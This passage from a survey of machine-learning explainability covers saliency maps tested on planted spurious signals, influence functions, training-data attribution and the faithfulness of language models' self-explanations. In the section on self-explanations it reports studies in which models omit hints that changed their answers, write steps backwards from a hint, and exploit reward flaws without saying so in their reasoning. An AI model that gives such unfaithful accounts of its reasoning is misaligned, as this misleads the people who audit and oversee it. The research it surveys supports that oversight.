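The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model did not. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean models matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of faulty models (0.71). An engineer who saw a highlighted tag would therefore learn little about whether the model used it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had also found that some attribution methods are especially likely to credit features that matter little to the model.

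The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag, even though three of the four methods produced quite different maps for faulty and clean models. But in practice, an engineer has no clean copy of the model to compare it with. Two clean models might also produce different maps, so a difference alone would not indicate a fault.

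No attribution method reliably detected the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if someone specifically tested for them, but not the blur. When the researchers tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between faulty and clean models. Ranking the training images worked for all three signals. The top images for a faulty model were more likely to contain the signal, but someone first had to choose a test image that contained it and then notice what the top images had in common.

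### People with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
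|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. Their figures are a little more favourable to explanations. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning rated the faulty model one point below the clean one, while people without explanations rated the two equally. An organisation might look more closely after a drop from 4 to 3, but it would not learn from the ratings what was wrong.

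### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than people can see. They also criticise the similarity scores. In their trial, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where perfect heatmaps scored 1. Adebayo's team had reported a similarity near zero for pairs of random images, so the score probably depends heavily on details such as how the maps are scaled.

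Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models on simple computer-generated pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier to tell faulty from clean models using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy on this test is the explainer divergence score. A score of 50%, the same as guessing, would mean that the classifier had found nothing useful in the explanations.

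With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time on one set of pictures and between 72% and 83% of the time on the other. Across the two sets, its accuracy ranged from 68% to 89% with influential training examples and from 57% to 74% with extracted concepts. On the first set, the classifier identified faulty models from their heatmaps almost every time, even when the picture contained no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

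This result is compatible with the earlier one. The heatmaps contained traces of the fault, but the classifier learned to find them from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or clean for that signal. An engineer who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. The classifier would be much more useful if training on tags and stripes also let it recognise a model that relies on blur, but the experiment did not test this.

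### Making sure the model has only one thing to use

A model that can use a planted signal might still rely partly on real features, in which case a map that highlights those features could be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity by changing the labels as well as the images. They took photographs of two similar bird species and relabelled them at random, so that the birds themselves carried no information about the labels. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness. More generally, if each label survives with probability r, then:

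highest expected accuracy without using the alteration = the larger of r and 1 − r

With random relabelling, r is 0.5, so a model that is right more than 95% of the time must be relying almost entirely on the alteration. About 70 of the 100 models were this accurate, and nearly all of their attribution should fall on the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

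The maps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. A model can learn that an image without a watermark is negative, but the image then contains nothing for a map to highlight. The maps were also unreliable for faint alterations, which people would most need help finding.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labeled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The model was right more than 97% of the time, so it had to be using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the model's attention weight, so someone looking for the most heavily weighted words would probably have missed them.

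One recommended check is a "dry run", in which developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature and test whether their explanation method finds it before applying the method to the real model. A method that fails is unsuitable for detecting signals of that kind. One that passes may still miss a different signal, as the different results for tags and blur show.

### Which examples caused the output?

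The training data can also supply the explanation itself. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut that statisticians had developed in the 1970s. It calculates how the model would respond to a tiny reduction in one example's weight, then extends that response in a straight line to complete removal:

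change in output when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g(output) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient g(z) is the rate at which the model's error on example z changes with each of its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). H is the curvature of the average training error, which measures how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The gradient g(output) is the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. Koh and Liang usually take the output to be the model's error on a new case.

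A model with one parameter that always predicts the mean of its training data will predict 5 if the data are 2, 4 and 9. If the training error for each example is half the squared difference, the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature is 1. The output is the parameter itself, so its gradient is also 1. The estimated change in the prediction from removing the 9 is therefore (1/3) × 1 × 1 × (−4) = −1.33. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives a prediction of 3, so the true change is −2.

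The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because the formula uses the curvature from all three examples when only two remain. For a mean, the true change is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate. That ratio is 1.5 here, but it would be only 1.001 with 1,000 examples. Removing many examples at once makes the error large again. For example, removing half the data changes the mean by twice the sum of the individual estimates.

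Koh and Liang used influence functions to find a fault they had planted in medical data. Their model used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. Its weights did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. The researchers then ranked the training patients by their influence on the prediction for one of the misclassified children, and the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

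In this case they needed only a prediction they knew to be wrong, and did not have to suspect the fault in advance. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied the same approach to text classifiers, though Adebayo and colleagues point out that the spurious signals in that work were known beforehand.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

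An influence estimate predicts how a model would change if certain training examples were removed, so researchers can test it by removing them and retraining the model. Koh and Liang removed one example at a time from the training data of a simple model that recognises handwritten digits, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

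The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the error, as in the example of the mean. A deep network's error has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. H also has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it in full for a network with billions of parameters, and approximating it adds more error. Adebayo's team avoided these difficulties by calculating influence for a linear model trained to imitate their network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the team's rankings explain a close copy of the network rather than the network itself.

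Random variation in training makes the estimates harder to check. Two networks trained on the same data can differ because they started from different random numbers or saw the examples in a different order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured this variation for a standard image classifier. For a typical test image, the variance due to chance was 3.4 times the variance due to which half of the training data the network saw. A single retraining therefore could not show how much of a change came from the missing examples.

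Researchers therefore usually test many subsets. They retrain the model on random halves of the training data, record each retrained model's output, and add up the influence scores of the examples in each half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual outputs, averaged over many test cases. Because it compares only rankings, the score does not fall when a method gets the size of every change wrong by the same factor, as happens with the mean.

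Chance variation lowers the score even if the method is perfect. Vary and colleagues give the relationship for an ordinary correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the ratio of the two variances and R is the number of times the researchers retrain on each half. For the image classifier, a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one retraining per half and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, λ is only 0.39, so a perfect method could score about 0.96 with five retrainings. EK-FAC, a leading version of influence functions for large networks, scored 0.464, so chance explains very little of its shortfall.

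Even a high score would not show that a method captures how examples work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds if its training data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any one group from the full data changes nothing, because the other group in its pair is still there. Testing each group separately would therefore suggest that none of them matters, although removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail.

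### Tracing facts in language models

The training data of language models contains many such substitutes, since many documents may state the same fact. Retraining these models hundreds of times also takes too much compute. *TRAK* (2023) and other work on language models therefore use a different test, called fact tracing. As *TRAK* describes it, researchers fine-tune a model on a set of texts, find the questions it answers correctly only afterwards, and test whether a method can identify the texts responsible.

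In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, made-up facts, such as which value a fictitious function returns. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned each one from the documents that stated it, so the correct sources were known. When each of 50 facts had one document, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right one first about 90% of the time. When each fact had 50 documents, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were correct. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's success to almost zero.

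Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods score a document. The few words that state the fact contribute little to a score averaged over the whole text. The standard training error makes this worse because it multiplies a word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once a model has learned a fact well enough to give the key word a probability of 99%, that word counts for only a hundredth as much. Removing this factor and averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring words raised one simple method's result from 1% to 100% in one test. Across six methods, the two changes raised results by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points.

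The researchers then removed the top-ranked documents from an older set of real facts and retrained the model. With the original scores, removing the largest number of documents lowered accuracy by 30% for EK-FAC and 8% for TRAK. Without the 1 − p factor, the drop for TRAK was 40%. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC was 46%. Retraining thus confirmed large improvements, but only for single-word answers and facts learned in fine-tuning. Tracing a long answer to all of a model's original training data is a much harder problem.

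A more exact method calculates the derivative through every step of training instead of assuming that training ended at a minimum of the loss. *MAGIC* (2025) does this and predicts the effect of removing data almost exactly on standard tests. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation covers every possible subset of the data for a given output, but it takes about as much computation as the training run. That may be practical for investigating one serious failure in a modest model, but it is far too much computation for explaining every answer of a large one.

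### Matching text is not evidence of influence

To find out where a language model's answer came from, a user might instead search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this across trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The tool uses a sorted index of the training text to find the longest passages that match the answer word for word, then ranks the documents containing those passages by how many distinctive words they share with the answer.

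Such a match proves that the passage was in the training data, which helps detect copied text, but not that the model would have answered differently without that passage. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, none of which was necessary for the model to produce it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction, and tests influence by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining the model from scratch.

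Influential examples may also look nothing like the output. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. Exact matching can fail even on near copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that after the variables in a piece of code are renamed, only short fragments still match, and these appear in many documents, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first.

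*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgments by an open language model. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The matches could show where some of the phrasing came from, but they give almost no evidence of why the model reached its decision.

Word matching can still be a good way to find relevant documents. In Yu's tests, a standard search formula based on shared words did better than the uncorrected versions of most of the influence methods. But the invented facts had distinctive names, which made them unusually easy to search for.

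### When nobody knows the flaw

A normal-looking saliency map should give little reassurance to an engineer who has no particular suspicion. In the tests with planted signals, a model could depend almost entirely on a blur or a missing watermark without the map making this clear. A suspicious map may be a false alarm, so it is more useful as a reason to run a direct test, such as adding the tag to other images.

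Influence estimates are a better starting point when the engineer has found a wrong prediction, as with the four children. But a spurious signal often appears in both the training and test data, and the model's predictions then look right. The engineer also has to work out what the influential examples have in common. That was easy for four children among 20,000 adults and older patients, but it would be much harder for X-rays that share a faint blur. Retraining can confirm that those X-rays mattered, but it doesn't show which of their features did.

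Another option is to search for patterns across many cases. *UNMASK* (2026) first searches the training data for attributes that are unusually common with one label, then tests whether the model relies on them. Users don't have to guess a signal in advance, but the method can find only attributes that the search can describe. The tool SpRAy groups thousands of saliency maps so that an unusual strategy stands out. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with data in which very few examples lacked the spurious signal. But methods that used explanations to correct a model generally worked better than correction methods that did not.

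## Do language models tell the truth about why they answered?

Language models' explanations of their answers are only partly true. Reading one usually makes it easier to predict how the model will answer a similar question. But explanations often omit something that changed the answer, and some describe a method the model did not use.

### A self-explanation is more generated text

LIME and SHAP scores at least depend on how the model behaves, but a self-explanation need not. A language model writes explanations as it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If a loan officer asks why it recommended a refusal, the model generates a suitable reply from the conversation so far, including its own answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation is separate from the one that produced the answer and isn't guaranteed to use the information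 behind the decision. The model could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Models learn to explain by imitating people's written explanations. When there is no record of why a model gave an answer, a false reason that sounds right can score as well in training as the true one.

It also matters whether the model writes its reasons before or after the answer. Many models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The model generates its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can influence the answer, while a justification written afterwards cannot.

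*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that models' explanations can leave out what influenced their answers. The researchers inserted their own reasoning into models' chains of thought, which reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely mentioned it when asked to explain them. One open model, Qwen3-235B, disclosed plausible insertions fairly often but blatantly inappropriate ones only 17.9% of the time.

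### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with what happened inside the model. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced two internal routes running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95.

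When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is valid and gives 95, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic.

Reasoning written before an answer can be false too. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning included finding the square root of 64, and researchers found that step inside the model. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning included a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

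The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the addition case, because the tracing method captures only a fraction of what a model computes. Interpreting the results for a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a person hours, so nobody can check explanations this way routinely.

### The hint test

An easier test is to add a hint that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using hints such as an answer attributed to an expert and worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that such hints changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks but never appeared in their chains of thought.

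The result is usually a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers changed by the hint

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects and graduate-level science. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

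Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, including several flagships from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as changing the answer only if the model switched to the hinted option. Across the five hints that added text to the question, this happened 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

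This does not show that newer models are more truthful, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both tests and scored 74.8% in Young's, almost double its earlier rate. Young's test used more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledging them, and the model itself may have changed. Even within Young's study, the rate depended heavily on how a program decided whether a model had acknowledged a hint. The table shows the rates, in percent, from two ways of scoring the same cases.

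| Hint | Answers changed | Rate from one AI judge | Rate from keywords, then three AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question contain the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got the answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

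The single judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to judges. The large gap for the professor hint suggests that models often mentioned the professor's opinion without giving it as a reason for their answer. Readers of that reasoning would know that the model had noticed the hint, but not that the hint had determined its answer.

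Some apparent omissions may also be cases where the answer switched by chance and there was no influence to disclose. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to first place, and it produced just 186 switches in 5,976 attempts. If small changes to a question cause about that many switches by chance, they could account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the first row.

Other studies also find that models acknowledge some kinds of hints more often than others. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A model may therefore disclose an influence that looks suspicious but leave out one that looks harmless.

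Young also searched for the hints' keywords in the models' final answers, the part users mainly read. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so a short reply that gave no reasons would also count as an omission.

### Does omitting a hint make an explanation false?

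In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as false, since any short account of a model leaves something out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then examined these failures with other tests.

One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and in up to 60% for one combination of model and hint.

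Another test separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written with a hint present and attached it to the question without the hint:

effect through the reasoning = probability of the hinted answer with the hint-influenced reasoning − probability with the original reasoning

The question contains no hint in either case, so any difference comes from the reasoning. For the professor hint, the effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The hint apparently led the models to write arguments for the professor's answer, and those arguments then influenced the final choice.

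Such reasoning is more than a story made up afterwards. But someone who reads it still does not learn where the arguments came from, which an auditor would want to know when checking whether a model gives in to authority.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a batch mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model's chance rose to almost 90% for a batch of 16. They see this as evidence that the explanations are incomplete rather than false. But the chance of finding at least one mention can only grow as the batch does. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a batch of 16 has an 89% chance of containing a mention:

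1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ = 0.89

A user who sees one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The AI judge was also poor at recognising mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the explanations it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the explanations that did. The researchers' conclusions held when they repeated some of their other tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

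### The prediction test

If an explanation gives a model's real reasons, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this principle in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hint tests will become uninformative as models get better at resisting hints, whereas a model should always respond to relevant changes in a case.

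The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast-cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, responses to bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Each question had two possible answers.

A model first answered a question and explained its answer. Another language model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer, then guessed how the first model would answer a related question. Outside the moral dilemmas, the related question described a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of questions with five different predictors, and measured how much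 of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing about 35% of their errors. The table shows five of the 18 models, with all figures in percent. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

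| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Explanations helped predictors for every model, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models gave the worst explanations, but among the commercial models, larger ones did not do clearly better. The explanations written for users were more useful to predictors than the chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

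Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors read it and then wrongly predict the model's answer to a related question. In one moral dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. A preference for sparing women could explain both choices, but the stated principle cannot. Explanations helped predictors least on these dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. For all four Gemma 3 models, explanations made predictions about the dilemmas less accurate.

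About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model, but this share does not exactly measure how many were false. Some predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, and some models give different answers when asked the same question twice. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education changed, but not when their race, sex or age changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant information and were not hiding social bias.

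Part of the average gain reflects the predictors' own tendency to expect changes that didn't happen. Without explanations, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. Any argument for the original answer might have had some of that effect, whether or not it gave the model's real reasons. The two strongest predictors gained only about five percentage points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. All five were language models, so the gains for human readers could differ.

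### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the gain depended on self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families.

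Other models' explanations therefore provided about 90% of the benefit. The model's own explanations led to roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred. The other models' explanations may still have been accurate, since different models often learn to rely on the same features. But most of the useful information was available to any capable model that saw the question and the answer.

The researchers interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. A model's own chain of thought could explain some of the advantage, but the Gemma 3 models do not produce one before answering and still had a small advantage. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) urges caution about this kind of evidence, citing research on grammar judgments in which a model's apparent advantage in reporting on itself came largely from similarity between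 models. A model may describe itself well without inspecting how it reached a particular answer, because its explanations and decisions draw on the same learned associations.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose a language model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant has high debts and has just changed jobs. The model usually refuses such applicants, so the explanation helps people predict its other decisions. But the model would have approved this loan if the file had not contained a note from the branch manager expressing doubts. The explanation does well on the prediction test, which varies debts and employment but never the note. It fails the hint test, which checks only whether the explanation mentions the note.

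Conversely, the explanation "I followed the manager's note" would pass the hint test but wouldn't help a reader predict what the model would do with a different level of debt.

The hint test also covers only cases in which someone has found an influence strong enough to change the answer. The prediction test averages over ordinary cases, so an explanation method can score well while failing badly in a small share of them. A bank that wants to know how a model generally treats debt should care more about the prediction test, but it needs the hint test if it suspects that managers' notes are swaying decisions.

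Neither test is a complete measure of truthfulness. A model could pass every hint test by listing everything in its prompt as an influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) addresses this by also counting false attributions. Models receive outside information with a question and end their answer by listing what they relied on. The researchers then combine two error rates:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) ÷ 2

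A model that always listed everything would score 50%, because it would omit nothing but have a false-attribution rate of 100%. A model that never listed anything would also score 50%.

### Comparing reports with measurements inside the model

A transcript cannot show why an explanation omits a hint. *What Would Falsify It?* notes that the computation behind the explanation may never have used the hint, or may have used it without naming it. Finding out which happened requires measurements inside the model.

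Researchers can test whether a model reports its internal states accurately by adding a known state and asking about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they added a pattern of internal activity that represented a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials it named the concept. Because the researchers had chosen the concept, they knew what a correct report would be and could test whether the internal state had caused it. They also required that the model not infer the answer from its own earlier text. They warn that models make up some of what looks like introspection.

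*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a planted concept and where it locates that concept. These experiments provide the best evidence that some self-reports depend on a model's internal state. But detecting a planted concept is much simpler than explaining how a combination of many facts about an applicant led to a refusal.

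In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Anthropic researchers investigated which internal information models can put into words. They measured how a small change in a model's internal activity would, on average, alter the words it produced then or later. They found a small set of representations that the model could report and use in reasoning, and a much larger amount of processing that it could not report. When they suppressed the reportable set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

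This could explain why Claude described the wrong method of addition. If the two routes were outside the reportable set, the model would have had little to base its description on except what people usually write about arithmetic. But the researchers' measurement is approximate, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that rewording the context changed a model's statements about its own state, such as "I'm uncertain", even when its functional state stayed the same. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

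### Can training make explanations more faithful?

Developers could train models to give truer explanations, but they need true explanations to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partial solution for short classification tasks. The researchers found a word that influenced a model's answer, wrote an explanation naming that word, and trained the model on many such examples. They call the examples "pseudo-faithful" because an explanation built around one influential word is probably closer to the truth than the model's original explanation, but still incomplete.

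Another solution is to change the prompt and record whether the model's decision changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions a change that altered the decision or omits one that did not. This test can be used to train models without anyone having to know their full reasoning. *Did the Model Use That?* applies similar training to models' lists of the sources they relied on and reports an improvement.

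*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead trains models to describe their internal features and mechanisms. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a model needs much less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this follows from how the models are built, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. This is a reason not to call the ability introspection, but a developer who only wants accurate explanations could still use the advantage.

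Training that rewards only correct answers seems to help less. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that it raised disclosure modestly at first, but then progress stalled. When such training taught models to exploit hints for rewards, this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

A model trained to disclose what influenced its answers may learn to mention only the kinds of hint used in training. Zaman and Srivastava raise this concern about a method that trains models to admit when they exploit flaws in their reward, because its test cases closely resembled the training examples. A stronger test would use influences that were not in the training, such as a college that reveals an applicant's gender.

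## Would a model simple enough to read solve the problem?

If a model is simple enough to read, people don't need a separate explanation of it, which might be wrong. On data in tables, such a model is often about as accurate as a complex one. However, researchers can so far make language models only partly readable, and people who can see how a model works do not necessarily make better decisions with it.

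### The argument against explaining complex models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin treats a post hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that tries to copy the first. If the copy matched the original on every input, a lender could use the copy and discard the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, it misrepresents the original in one case in ten, and a person who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it, and that high-stakes decisions should use models that need no separate explanation.

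A copy can also give the same outputs as the original for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending when deciding bail and parole. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a copy could use race even if COMPAS did not. COMPAS might still disadvantage Black defendants by using age and criminal history, which can act as proxies for race.

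Complexity also makes data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With only three facts per form, 3% would.

### Can an approximation be accurate enough?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Madsen and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, provided that training prepared the model for those changes. By that standard, a copy that correctly predicts the effect of an extra £5,000 of income might serve a loan applicant well, even if it fails on larger changes.

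The 90% example is also less damaging than it looks, because a lender can run both the model and the copy on every applicant and withhold the explanation whenever their outputs differ. This check would not catch a copy that reaches the same output for different reasons, as in the COMPAS example. Such errors matter more to a refused applicant, who has only one explanation, than to a developer looking for patterns across thousands of applications.

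Rudin's argument also applies only to explanations that approximate the model. A counterfactual explanation, such as the statement that an income of £45,000 would have secured a loan, doesn't do that, and the lender can confirm it by running the model. Rudin replies that counterfactual explanations still don't help people combine a model's output with facts the model lacks. COMPAS, for instance, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for the seriousness themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. They could see the omission in a readable model.

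The argument therefore shows that a simpler copy of a model will contain errors, but not that these errors make the copy useless. The argument is strongest where a readable model would be just as accurate, because there is then little reason to accept the errors.

### A model that thought asthma was protective

The standard example of the benefit of readability comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted this most accurately, but a less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

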